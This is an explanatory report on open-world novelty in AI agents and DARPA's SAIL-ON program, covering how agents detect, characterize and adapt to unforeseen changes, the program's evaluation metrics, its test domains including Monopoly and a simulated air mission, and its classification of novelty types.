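# Open-world novelty: formal theories and DARPA's SAIL-ON program

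## Agents built for a closed world

Research on open-world novelty in artificial intelligence concerns how agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) perform when their surroundings change in ways nobody planned for. Most agents begin in a *closed world*, such as chess, where their design or training covers every kind of object, action and rule they will meet. In an *open world*, objects, actions, rules or goals can appear or change after the agent starts operating. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) gives the example of an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that strays into a region where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and the chemistry around a volcanic vent degrades its batteries.

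The topic took its present form in 2019, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a program called SAIL-ON to build agents that can cope with such changes. The call for proposals, the Defense Sciences Office's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), gave a working definition of a *novelty* as a situation that violates an explicit or implicit assumption in the agent's model of the world. Whether a situation is novel therefore depends on what that model contains.

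### States, actions and operators

Researchers commonly model an agent's world in one of two ways. One is the Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R$ gives the reward for each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for picking actions, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

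The board game Monopoly fits this scheme. Up to four players roll dice to move around a board, buy properties and charge each other rent, and the last one to avoid bankruptcy wins. A state records each player's position, cash and properties. Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, write the game as a tuple of this kind with a separate action set for each player. $T$, $R$ and the policy are all defined over $S$ and $A$, so an action outside $A$ has no probability.

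The other way is a planning domain, which opens up the states and says what they are made of. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, define one as $\langle \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{F}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{O} \rangle$: known entities, known predicates (properties and relations that can be true or false of those entities), symbolic states and *operators*. An operator is the entry for one action. It lists the preconditions, which must hold before the action, and the effects, which hold after it. The operator for paying a jail fine in the Monopoly agent of Thai and colleagues comes to this:

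- preconditions: the player is in jail and has at least $50;
- effects: the player is out of jail and has $50 less.

A planning task adds a starting state and a goal, and a plan is an ordered list of operators that leads from that state to the goal. In this report, an agent's *domain model* is its whole description of what exists, which actions are possible and what they do. Its *vocabulary* is the set of objects, properties, relations and actions in which that description is written. The goal uses the same vocabulary. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, considers a fixed goal language over a fixed set of concepts a mark of closed-world design, and distinguishes what a system can represent from what its designer knows and from what is possible at all. A narrow system can represent no more than its task requires.

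### An opponent takes out a loan

Thai and colleagues describe a change to Monopoly that lets one player ask another for a loan and repay it over a period they agree on. In a hypothetical example, an agent's model of the game does not include this action. An opponent, Ann, has $60 and lands on one of the agent's properties, where the rent is $200. According to the model, she must raise money from her properties, make a trade or go bankrupt. Instead, she borrows $300 from a third player, Ben, promises to repay him $330 within five turns, and pays the rent. The agent has received its $200, Ann has $160 left, Ben has $300 less, and no property has changed hands.

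Other surprises in the same game are much easier to handle. Suppose Ann had instead traded three railroads for one cheap street, a bargain the agent had never seen. The trade operator already covers this exchange and predicts the result to the dollar. The trade is a *new instance of a known kind*. It is not a novelty in SAIL-ON's sense because it breaks no assumption. Thai and colleagues draw the same contrast in chess, between a bishop move a player has not seen before and a new piece with its own rules.

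Or suppose that the jail fine changes. Thai and colleagues work through this example of a *changed value of a known quantity*. A jailed player with $500 pays the fine. The model predicts that the player will have $450 left, but the agent observes $477. The agent then considers every whole value from 1 to 500 for the fine and rejects those that don't predict the observed cash. Only 23 remains, so the agent replaces 50 with 23 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The search works because the model already includes the fine as a quantity and the agent varies nothing else. If two quantities were suspect, many pairs of values could fit a single observation.

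The same repair fails on the loan. To explain Ann's $160, the rent would have to be minus $100, but the agent has just collected $200 in rent. No value of rent, fine or salary explains Ben's loss as well. Since "cash" is in its vocabulary, the agent could add an unnamed event that moves $300 from Ben to Ann, but this would correct the balances without recording the debt. Two games can have the same positions, balances and title deeds and still go differently because Ann owes Ben $330 in only one of them. An agent with no predicate for owing represents both as the same state, so the repayment will look like another inexplicable transfer. The loan is *something the vocabulary cannot express*. The agent needs a new relation between players and new operators for lending and repaying, and has to learn the operators' preconditions and effects by watching or trying them.

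How far a change falls outside an agent's vocabulary is a poor guide to how much the change matters. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) uses the example of Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties in Monopoly, which form one color group. A player must own a whole group before building on any of it. If Boardwalk alone is changed to lime green, a color new to the board, each property becomes a complete group and its owner can build on it immediately. Changing both to lime green has almost no effect, although the color is just as foreign to the agent.

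### Detection, characterization and accommodation

An agent facing a novelty has three jobs, which *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) sets out in order. *Detection* is reporting that a novelty has occurred. *Characterization* is working out what has changed, in relation to what the agent already knows. *Accommodation*, which some papers call adaptation, is changing behavior so that performance holds up or recovers. In the jail fine example, the agent detects the novelty when it notices a balance of 477 instead of the expected 450. It characterizes the novelty by working out that the fine is now 23, and accommodates it by planning with the new figure, perhaps by being more willing to pay to leave jail.

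An agent can do some of these jobs without the others. If the simulator gives the agent a log of the other players' moves, the agent can detect the loan by finding an entry that isn't on its list of known actions, and Thai and colleagues include this check. It can't learn the interest or due dates from that entry alone. An agent can also accommodate a change without characterizing it. For example, it might learn by trial and error to hold more cash in the changed game and never represent a debt. Langley divides the work similarly, into monitoring, diagnosis and repair, and adds two conditions that make it hard. The changes are sudden and unannounced, and the agent has only limited experience from which to revise what it knows. The changes must also last long enough to be worth learning.

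### Noise, anomalies and distribution shift

Monopoly is unpredictable even when its rules don't change. Kejriwal and Thomas attribute the variation in the ordinary game to chance, such as dice rolls, and to other players' decisions. A model can account for it by assigning probabilities, so an unlikely roll doesn't violate the model's assumptions. A total of 13 from two ordinary dice would violate them immediately. A loaded die is harder to detect, because any single roll is also possible with a fair die.

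*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni et al., 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that uses a Dirichlet distribution to keep a running estimate of the odds for each face of each die. In effect, the distribution adds observed rolls to a stock of imaginary earlier ones. If the stock is 60 rolls, ten per face, one six moves the estimated chance of a six from 0.167 to 11/61, or 0.180. Fifteen sixes in thirty rolls move it to 25/90, or 0.278, by which time it is reasonable to suspect a loaded die. Any agent that watches for novelty has to trade false alarms against delay when it sets how much evidence to require.

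An anomaly is an observation that departs from expectation, whatever the cause. In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022), the agent compares what it perceives with what its model predicted, and searches for a better model when the discrepancy is large enough. A faulty sensor reading can produce an anomaly in an unchanged world, and a real novelty can go a long time without producing one. Thai and colleagues give the example of a rule that a player who improves one property in a color group must improve the others equally, which nobody will notice until a player completes a group and builds on it.

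Distribution shift in machine learning usually means that familiar inputs arrive in different proportions, as when opponents start bidding higher at auctions. Statistical methods suit this kind of change when there is enough data. Kejriwal and Thomas call the novelty they care about structural rather than distributional, with observations that are few, discrete and hard to treat purely quantitatively. The two kinds can overlap. A loaded die shifts the distribution of rolls, and because it violates the assumption of fair dice, it is also a novelty for any agent that made that assumption.

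### Classifiers that answer "none of these"

Image classifiers have a simpler version of the problem. An ordinary classifier divides the entire space of possible inputs among the classes it trained on, so, as *Managing the unknown* (2023) explains, it assigns anything unknown to one of those classes. Dietterich and colleagues encountered this with a system for identifying stream insects, which biologists count to judge water quality. The system learned 54 taxa from about 100 specimens each and reached roughly 90% accuracy. But the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. In tests, the system had an error rate of about 20% at separating novel classes from the 54 it knew, and Dietterich judged it unusable until that problem was solved.

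*Open-set recognition* gives the classifier a further answer, "none of these". One line of work makes the danger precise as open space risk. Call the region far from all training examples open space, $O$, and let $f(x)$ be 1 wherever the classifier assigns a given class and 0 elsewhere. The risk is the share of the assigned region that lies in open space:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int f(x)\,dx}$$

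A classifier runs less risk if it assigns less of the space far from its training examples to known classes, but if it draws its boundaries too tightly, it rejects real members of those classes. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) extended the idea to systems that also learn the new classes. This difference matters for agents. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020), by Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, defines an open-set recognizer as a system that keeps its original list of classes forever. It can reject an input as unknown but can't learn a new class from it.

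*Learning and the Unknown* (Boult and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier can't detect unknown classes by rejecting whatever it is unsure about, because "uncertain is not unknown". Most neural classifiers use the softmax function to turn raw scores into probabilities that sum to one over the known classes. An animal that looks half like a cat and half like a dog may get 0.5 for each, yet it may be an ordinary dog. A creature of no known class might score 8 for cat and 1 for dog, which softmax turns into a 99.9% probability of cat. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) agrees that a threshold on softmax rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes.

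Later results only partly support this. In an experiment Dietterich reports, with 80 known and 20 novel image classes, the best simple signal of novelty was the size of the largest raw score. It achieved 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, so confidence does carry some information about novelty. Dietterich's explanation is that the networks detect when familiar features are missing but not when additional ones are present, so they still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant.

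### The 2019 diagnosis of earlier AI

The Defense Sciences Office wrote that open-set methods were reasonably accurate on well-defined tasks, such as spotting letters mixed into a set of digits, but did not extend to changes in environment, task, context or goals while a system is running. A classifier can stop once it answers "none of these", but an agent playing Monopoly still has to choose a move after it encounters something new.

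The solicitation briefly criticized other approaches in the field. It said that expert systems, which reason from rules written by specialists, had failed partly because they were brittle and their rules were expensive to keep current. Case-based reasoning was supposed to adapt old solutions to new situations, but in practice it only retrieved similar old cases. Transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another, required careful engineering before deployment and did nothing during use. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and Libratus, which plays poker, had generated vast amounts of training data for games whose inputs, outputs and rules never changed. Developers of self-driving cars handled unexpected situations by retraining the cars on many more miles of driving.

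This is a funding call arguing for its own program, and it gives each tradition about a sentence. Its complaint that deep learning is highly sensitive to imperceptibly changed examples concerns a different weakness, since an image with a few altered pixels still shows a known kind of thing. Its other complaints share a sound point about timing, which is that people adapted the system, or it adapted through massive training, before deployment or between deployments. Langley made a related argument against relying on reinforcement learning, which learns from reward by trial and error. It needed millions of runs, and a vehicle in unfamiliar water has no simulator to run them in. Langley thought older fields such as fault diagnosis, plan monitoring and theory revision each held part of the answer, but that none was sufficient alone.

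The diagnosis reflects the systems of its time. By 2024 Dietterich was arguing that large language models and other foundation models, which train on as much data as their makers can gather, could represent nearly everything their designers know, though what they learn may be unreliable. The training data of such a model certainly includes text about loans. But when the model is connected to a planner, the vocabulary problem returns in the planner. *SCOPE* (2026), which joins large models to classical planners, says a central challenge is that the planner's symbols must describe the real environment without gaps, and so must grow along with it.

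## 2019: the DARPA program and how it tested agents

The Defense Sciences Office also objected to how researchers tested agents' ability to handle novelty. The people who built an agent usually invented the surprises too, so they knew what to prepare it for. In SAIL-ON, separate teams created the surprises and kept them secret from the teams that built the agents.

DARPA announced SAIL-ON in February 2019 in *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, in which the program's manager, Ted Senator, used chess to explain the aim. He asked how an AI system would recognize that the board had grown in the middle of a game, that rooks could now move like bishops, or that the goal was now to capture all the opponent's pawns. The system would have to detect the change, characterize it and accommodate it, and then update its model of the world.

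### Separate teams for agents and surprises

The solicitation followed in March and described three groups. The first would write *novelty generators*, programs that insert changes into a test environment without telling the agent. Each team in this group took one domain, such as a board game or an image recognition task, that already had an AI system whose normal performance could serve as a baseline. The Defense Sciences Office preferred generators that produced changes unpredictably over ones that picked from a long prepared list. The second group would build the agents. The third, a government team of laboratories and federally funded research centers, would test the agents independently and prepare a test with military content.

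*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) lists ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, which wrote the generators. Washington State Magazine reports eight agent teams and four evaluation teams. The grants were modest for a military program. Washington State University's evaluation team received just over $1 million, and the team from the University of Southern California and Purdue that built the Monopoly tests received an initial $1.2 million.

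The program was planned to run for 42 months in three phases. The first phase, of 18 months, was for infrastructure and initial capabilities. The next two, of 12 months each, would bring harder challenges and the military test, and the government could decline to fund either. Each phase had a midterm and a final evaluation, and DARPA could use the midterm one to lower targets that had proved too ambitious. According to Baker (2020), in *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?*, work began in November 2019, so the 42 months would end in the spring of 2023.

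Holder and colleagues describe two safeguards against preparing agents for the tests in advance. A firewall separated the evaluators from the agent builders, and every agent faced tests in several domains, which made it less useful to tune an agent to the likely surprises of one game. By the end of the program, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains, as well as in the military domain.

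The builders still knew which domains their agents would enter and that something was going to change. The designers of Langley's underwater vehicle didn't know to expect a change. The builders also helped to maintain the novelty hierarchy, the program's list of novelty types, so they had discussed the kinds of changes their agents would face, though they hadn't seen the changes themselves. Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet, even in simulation.

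### The domains

The evaluation teams built five interactive domains, in which the agent acts and sees the consequences:

- Monopoly, where a change might let players buy houses without completing a color group, or end the game after 100 turns.
- CartPole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a cart by moving the cart from side to side. Evaluators could add wind or tilt the ground.
- ViZDoom, a version of the shooting game Doom. In one change the spare ammunition disappears, so an agent that fires freely runs out.
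- Angry Birds, in which the agent launches birds at structures to destroy the pigs inside. It depends on physics such as gravity and friction.
- Minecraft, the game of gathering materials and crafting objects from them.

Two further domains were perceptual. In one, the system recognized images. In the other, it used a smart home's sensors to tell whether the resident was cooking, cleaning or exercising, and the novelty might be a broken sensor or a resident who opens and closes the front door without leaving. Unlike an agent in an interactive domain, a recognition system can't experiment with a new object to see what it does, so Holder and colleagues note that it needs outside feedback, such as the right labels for some of the new images.

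### One change per trial

Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out how a test ran. The unit is an *episode*, one complete attempt at the task, such as a game of Monopoly or a level of Angry Birds. A *trial* is a long series of episodes, and it goes as follows:

1. The agent, already trained on the ordinary version of the task, starts with ordinary episodes. It doesn't know how many there will be.
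2. At some point the evaluators switch to a changed version without notice. Every later episode in the trial uses that version.
3. The agent attempts each episode once, in the given order. After each, the evaluators record its score and the probability it assigns to a change having occurred. A probability above a threshold set by the agent counts as an alarm.
4. After the last episode the evaluators reset the agent to its initial state, so that it carries nothing over to the next trial.

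Evaluators compare each agent with a *baseline agent*, which plays the ordinary version well but has no means of handling novelty. They run many trials with the same change because one trial is weak evidence. Pinto and colleagues used 18 changes to Angry Birds, with 50 trials for each. Each trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones, for a total of roughly 100,000 levels per agent.

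Pinto and colleagues assume that there is only one change per trial and that the agents have this information. This makes the problem easier because an agent never has to check whether the old rules have returned, a second change has been added to the first, or the world is drifting slowly.

### Scores for detection

For each trial $t$ in a set $T$, let $FP_t$ be the number of ordinary episodes in which the agent raised an alarm, and $TP_t$ the number of changed episodes in which it did. The share of *correctly detected trials* is

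$$\text{CDT} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}[FP_t = 0 \text{ and } TP_t > 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One alarm before the change spoils the whole trial. It makes no difference whether the alarm comes one episode early or fifteen, because the agent had no way of knowing how close the change was. The share of trials with false alarms is

$$\text{WDT} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}[FP_t > 0].$$

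In the remaining trials the agent never raised an alarm. The third score measures delay. If $n_t$ is the number of changed episodes that pass before the first alarm, the average number of episodes needed to detect the novelty is

$$\text{IDN} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{CDT}}}\sum_{t \text{ correct}} n_t,$$

where $N_{\text{CDT}}$ is the number of correctly detected trials and the sum covers only those trials. An agent that catches only the obvious cases can therefore have a short average delay, and the two numbers need reading together.

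Pinto and colleagues devised these scores because the usual ones ranked agents wrongly. In tests with one change to Angry Birds, their Agent A never correctly detected the change and raised false alarms in 10% of trials. In tests with another change, Agent B correctly detected it in 54% of trials and raised no false alarms. Yet Agent A had the higher accuracy, which is the share of levels an agent correctly labels as ordinary or changed. It scored 0.16, and Agent B scored 0.14. Some of Agent A's accuracy came from its false alarms, which stayed on after the change and then counted as correct.

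The new scores have weaknesses too. A trial counts fully toward CDT even if the agent raises a single alarm and then withdraws it. Agent B's alarm seldom stayed on. It raised an alarm in only 4% of the changed levels, which is about seven levels in 100 when spread over the trials it got right. For agents that waver, Pinto and colleagues suggest a stricter count of trials in which the alarm persists. Results can also depend on the length of a trial, although Pinto and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it and the formulas don't include it. Agent B needed 53 changed levels on average before its first alarm, so it would have missed many of those detections if the trials had ended after 30.

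### Scores for the reaction

Detecting a change is of little use to an agent that then loses every game. *Novelty reaction performance* compares the agent after the change with the baseline agent before it. With $P$ for the average score per episode, Pinto and colleagues define it for one trial as

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}} + P_{\text{agent, after}}}$$

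and average it over trials. A value of 0.5 means that the agent does as well in the changed world as the baseline agent did in the ordinary one. Holder and colleagues use the same name for the plain ratio $P_{\text{agent, after}} / P_{\text{baseline, before}}$, where the same result is 1. Anyone comparing papers from the program has to check which definition they use, since 0.8 on the second scale is 0.44 on the first.

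On either scale the score depends partly on the change itself. If a change makes the game harder, even the best possible agent may fall short of the old level, and if it makes the game easier, an agent can exceed that level without adapting at all. The *asymptotic* version avoids this by comparing both agents on the same changed episodes, at the end of the trial, after the agent has had time to adapt:

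$$\text{ANRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, end}}}{P_{\text{baseline, end}} + P_{\text{agent, end}}}$$

Here "end" usually means the last 10% of the changed episodes. A score above 0.5 means the agent beats the baseline agent. Another score, double-ended novelty reaction performance (DNRP), replaces the baseline's average with the agent's own average over the first 10% of changed episodes, so it measures whether the agent improved.

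One of the 18 changes to Angry Birds made the game harder and showed clearly that an agent can detect a change without accommodating it. Agent A detected the change correctly in 84% of trials, after about nine levels on average, and raised a false alarm in the other 16%. Its NRP and ANRP were both 0.00, so it gained almost nothing from knowing that the game had changed. Agent B detected the change in every trial, after about eight levels, and had an NRP of 0.12 and an ANRP of 0.74. Its NRP was low mostly because the game was harder, and it did almost three times as well as the baseline agents in the same conditions.

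Agent B's DNRP was 0.50, meaning it was no better at the end than at the start, which weakens the evidence for Pinto and colleagues' conclusion that it had adapted. Either it adapted within the first few levels or its ordinary way of playing already suited the changed game. Holder and colleagues found agents of the second kind during the program and call them *robust* because their methods didn't depend on the details that changed.

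### An invented trial of 100 games

Suppose an agent plays 100 games of four-player Monopoly, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. From game 21 on, the other players can lend each other money, as Ann and Ben did earlier. The agent's reported probability of a change first exceeds its threshold of 0.5 at game 27 and stays above it for the remaining games.

The baseline agent wins 10 of the 20 ordinary games, or 0.50 per game. The new agent wins 32 of the 80 changed games (0.40), including one of the first eight (0.125) and four of the last eight (0.50). The baseline agent wins two of the last eight changed games (0.25).

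| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | no alarm in games 1–20, alarms from game 27 | 1 |
| WDT | no alarm in games 1–20 | 0 |
| IDN | no alarm in changed games 21–26 | 6 |
| NRP, as in Pinto and colleagues | 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40) | 0.44 |
| NRP, as in Holder and colleagues | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.80 |
| ANRP | 0.50 / (0.25 + 0.50) | 0.67 |
| DNRP | 0.50 / (0.125 + 0.50) | 0.80 |

The agent detected the change after six games, performed a fifth below the normal level over the whole changed period, and finished well ahead of the baseline agent. If it had raised a single alarm in game 12, CDT would be 0, WDT would be 1 and IDN would have no value, even if it had played the same way.

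A robust agent whose strategy never involved loans, and which won half its games both before and after the change, would also have an ANRP of 0.67. Its DNRP would be 0.50, so evaluators need both measures. Eight games is also a very small sample. One more win at the end would have raised the new agent's ANRP to 0.71, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.60. If the baseline agent had lost all of the last eight games, the new agent would have scored the maximum of 1 with a single win.

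### The novelty response curve

These scores reduce a trial to a few numbers, whereas the *novelty response curve*, which Langley proposed in 2019, plots performance against time and marks each change in the environment. Performance falls after each change and recovers as the agent adapts, so a run with several changes gives a scalloped line.

How far an agent's performance drops after a change and how long it takes to recover can vary separately. Langley suggested, for example, that a change to the whole environment, such as thicker water for an underwater vehicle, would hurt performance more than a local change, but that agents would recover from it faster because every action would give them evidence about it. The program's published scores can't fully test this idea because they give the delay before detection and the level of performance early and late in the changed period, but not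 the number of episodes the agent took to recover.

Single runs are noisy, so Langley wanted averages over tens of trials. But changes should come at random times so that agents can't anticipate them, and the drops in performance then don't line up across runs. At game 40, one run may be recovering while another hasn't reached its change, so their average describes neither. Scaling the segments between changes to equal length hides how quickly agents adapt. If an agent recovers in ten games in both a 20-game segment and a 60-game segment, its recovery takes up half of the first scaled segment but only a sixth of the second.

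Even if every run starts from the moment of change, an average can hide how the agent recovered. Imagine five runs in which the win rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then jumps back in a single step, after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 games. Twelve games after the change, two runs have recovered and three haven't, so the average is 0.32, although the agent never played at that rate in any run. The averaged curve rises in small steps and resembles gradual learning. Gradual improvement suggests learning by trial and error, whereas one would expect a sudden jump from an agent that finds and corrects the wrong entry in its domain model, like the agent that replaced a jail fine of 50 with 23. Langley proposed measuring the time to detection and the rate of improvement afterwards separately in each run. He considered comparing one whole system with another, as ANRP does, the least informative kind of experiment.

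### The military scenario

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the military test, a simulated mission called Scenario Zero. An agent controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store and evade two nearby surface-to-air missile launchers. In the ordinary version, the missiles have a fixed range and the agent completes the mission. Then the missiles' range increases. An agent that doesn't notice the change keeps sending aircraft along the same route, and the launchers shoot them down.

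The evaluators began with fixed ranges of 50, 55 and 60 km for an easy, a medium and a hard version. They planned to draw ranges at random around those values later, so that no two battles would be quite alike. As in the games, a series of battles starts out ordinary and the change arrives after a set number of them. The scoring has three levels:

- 1 if the agent destroys the target within the time limit and loses no aircraft;
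- 0.5 if it doesn't destroy the target but loses no aircraft and stays within the time limit;
- 0 if it fails to destroy the target and loses aircraft, or if it exceeds the time limit.

The middle score makes aborting the mission similar to the classifier's "none of these". An agent that can tell that its model no longer fits, but can't work out a new plan, gets credit for aborting. An agent that flies on and expects either 1 or 0 has an expected score equal to its chance of success, so to maximize its score it should abort whenever it thinks that chance is below one half. A commander who values the jet much more than the ammunition store would want it to abort even at higher chances of success. The scheme has no score for destroying the target but losing the jet.

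Chadwick and colleagues infer what the agent understood from how the mission ends. They count an abort as accurate detection and a win as accurate detection and characterization. This is a weak inference, since an agent might win because its usual route happens to stay outside the longer range, or abort every mission regardless of what the missiles can do. An agent that correctly infers the new range a moment too late scores 0, which counts as detecting nothing. Chadwick and colleagues planned to add the detection and reaction scores of Pinto and colleagues, which would separate what the agent reports from how the mission ends.

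In Scenario Zero, the missile sites may receive a new objective, such as hunting the jet instead of defending the store, but the agent's own goal has to stay the same, because changing it would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Keeping the goal fixed made scores from before and after the change comparable, but it also meant that the scenario couldn't test the kind of change Senator had asked about in chess, where the object of the game changes.

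### What DARPA has published about the results

DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page marks the program as complete but gives no results. Web searches found no final report from the agency, though one may exist in a technical archive. The article by Holder and colleagues is the closest to an official account, since Senator is one of its four authors. It mentions three major evaluations, each with more novelty types and domains than the one before, but does not fully review the results. The scores are spread across the teams' own papers and a public code repository.

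The article's first general lesson is that performance after a change didn't depend directly on accurate detection, as Agent A's zeros and the robust agents also suggest. Watching for novelty takes effort away from playing well, so agents have to balance the two.

In the final phase, the agents had to characterize what had changed, using the categories of the novelty hierarchy and a language that the agent and domain teams had agreed on. The agent teams developed methods for this, but characterization didn't significantly improve adaptation. This is surprising if, as Langley thought, an agent has to diagnose a fault before it can repair it. But the result doesn't settle whether diagnosis is necessary, because a label such as "new interaction" doesn't specify what an agent should do differently, and a language agreed in advance has a fixed vocabulary. An agent may need a much more specific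 description, such as the preconditions and effects of lending, before characterization helps it adapt.

Holder and colleagues consider the firewall essential, but say that peer reviewers have difficulty verifying results when the novelties and the methods of generating them are hidden. The program's solicitation had asked for measures of novelty that correspond to the difficulty it causes for AI systems. Six years later, that aim was still unmet, and Holder and colleagues write that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because it depends so heavily on the agent.

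### Getting better through disruption

The program asked agents to recover their earlier performance and ideally to exceed it. In 2024, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and two colleagues argued for a stricter standard in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*. Three of the four had led SAIL-ON teams. They distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning, and hold that a fully developed system should be *antifragile*. Such a system, like the immune system in their example, withstands adverse events as a robust system does, but also adapts to them quickly and becomes better at handling them.

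SAIL-ON's trials couldn't have shown whether an agent met this standard, because each trial contained only one change and the evaluators reset the agent afterward. The agent had no chance to use what it learned from one change to handle the next one better. High reaction scores aren't sufficient evidence either, because an agent can exceed its old level if the change makes the game easier. Langley's curve would be a better test if the run contained several changes of similar difficulty and the agent kept what it had learned. For an antifragile agent, the later dips would be shallower or shorter than the earlier ones.

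## From 2019: classifying and measuring novelty

To judge whether two changes are equally difficult, researchers need to classify changes and measure how much each one reduces an agent's performance. SAIL-ON began with the classification. At a meeting for prospective applicants in March 2019, Senator presented nine types of novelty, which Langley lists as object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context.

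The Defense Sciences Office numbered the levels of its list and called it a hierarchy. It at first expected higher levels to be harder, since it asked applicants for changes that would grow more difficult along the hierarchy. It also warned that the order might be wrong, that levels might be missing or redundant, and that the list ignored other factors, such as whether a change is local or global. Applicants could propose a different hierarchy if they gave examples of every level in at least two domains.

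### From nine types to eight levels

The teams revised the list during the program, and by January 2022 it had eight levels in three tiers. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) illustrates every level with an extended version of CartPole in which several agents each control a cart and loose blocks move among them.

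| Level | What is new | Example in the extended CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| *Single entities* | | |
| 1. Objects | Things that don't pursue goals | Blocks start at twice their usual speed |
| 2. Agents | Other entities that do pursue goals | Other agents push with a different force |
| 3. Actions | Goal-directed behavior of other agents | Agents can transfer a cart's speed to a block |
| *Multiple entities* | | |
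| 4. Relations | Fixed relationships between entities | Carts must keep a minimum distance from each block |
| 5. Interactions | Behavior that affects several entities | An agent can take control of a nearby cart |
| *Complex phenomena* | | |
| 6. Environments | Conditions that can affect the whole task and don't depend on any one entity | A jolt of gravity tilts the poles every 20 time units |
| 7. Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | Agents score by how long they last, not by winning |
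| 8. Events | Changes that no agent chose to cause | A moving patch of gravity pulls on carts that are in motion |

The examples for levels 6 and 8 both involve gravity. The jolt depends only on time, whereas the patch pulls on a cart only if the cart is moving, which the agent partly controls. Molineaux and colleagues use this combination of triggers to separate events from environments.

Other papers from the program call the sixth level "rules". *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) defines it as new global constraints on all entities. Its examples of rules include the lanes a driver may use and, in Monopoly, the ban on spending money one doesn't have. A gust of wind in CartPole fits "environments" better than "rules".

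The first three types on the old list no longer have their own levels. Every level now covers new classes, attributes and representations of whatever it concerns, so a new kind of opponent and a familiar kind with a new color both belong under agents. The new list adds levels for agents, actions and events, and drops context and capabilities. Without capabilities, a weakening of the tested agent's own motor has no obvious place on the list, because "actions" covers only the behavior of other agents. The goals level similarly covers the goals of other agents, and includes changes to the tested agent's own goal only where a teammate or a visible change in reward communicates them.

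A single change can fit several levels. In the Monopoly example, Ben's loan to Ann is an action by another player, and also an interaction because it leaves one player owing another. Chadwick and colleagues put each change in the level that fits best, and accept that the list may not cover everything. According to Molineaux and colleagues, the teams that generated novelties applied different standards because the definitions were ambiguous.

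By 2023 the program had largely given up the idea that the level numbers indicate difficulty. Molineaux and colleagues write that the word "hierarchy" is kept for historical reasons and that changes of varying difficulty can arise at every level, although higher levels may require more sophisticated models of the world. By then the teams had added grades of easy, medium and hard within the levels.

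### Langley's description of an environment

Langley first asked what an environment consists of, then treated a novelty as a transformation of one of its parts. He also stated the agent's problem in terms of inputs and outputs. The inputs are an agent architecture, expertise that supports acceptable performance in a range of environments, and limited experience of a changed environment where the agent performs worse.

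The agent must find out when the changes occurred and how to revise its expertise to restore acceptable performance. The statement leaves open whether people wrote the original expertise or the agent learned it. The agent must also revise its knowledge faster than the world changes, which Langley believes rules out relearning everything.

Besides monitoring, diagnosis and repair, Langley gives such an agent a performance component, which pursues the mission through perception, inference, planning and control. In his underwater vehicle, monitoring might detect that the vehicle keeps veering to the right. Diagnosis would generate possible causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and choose between them. Repair might then supply a new model of the propeller. This division lets researchers ask which component a particular change impairs. Langley expected noisy sensors, for example,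 to slow the discovery that the world has changed but not to affect diagnosis or repair.

His description of the environment has four parts: space and time, structures, processes and constraints. He thought each type on the 2019 list matched some part of it.

| Part of the environment | Example of a transformation | Matching type from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Space and time: the extent of the world and quantities that vary across it, such as salinity | Ocean currents reverse | Environment |
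| Physical structures: objects and their categories | A new species appears | Object classes, object attributes |
| Mental structures: agents' perceptions and beliefs | An agent changes its belief about who is an ally | Representations |
| Physical processes: motion, heat, chemical reactions | Hailstorms begin | Interactions |
| Control processes: what agents' actions do | Jumping becomes possible | Capabilities |
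| Perceptual processes: how objects give rise to perceptions | A sensor develops a blind spot | None |
| Physical constraints: what can and can't happen | A reaction requires a different temperature | Relations |
| Mental constraints: goals, values and social norms | The rules of a race change | Goals, context |

The match is only one-way, since perceptual processes have no counterpart on the program's list. Langley also separates the environment from the agent's model of it, which may use a completely different notation. A blind spot affects what the agent can learn about an object but not the object itself.

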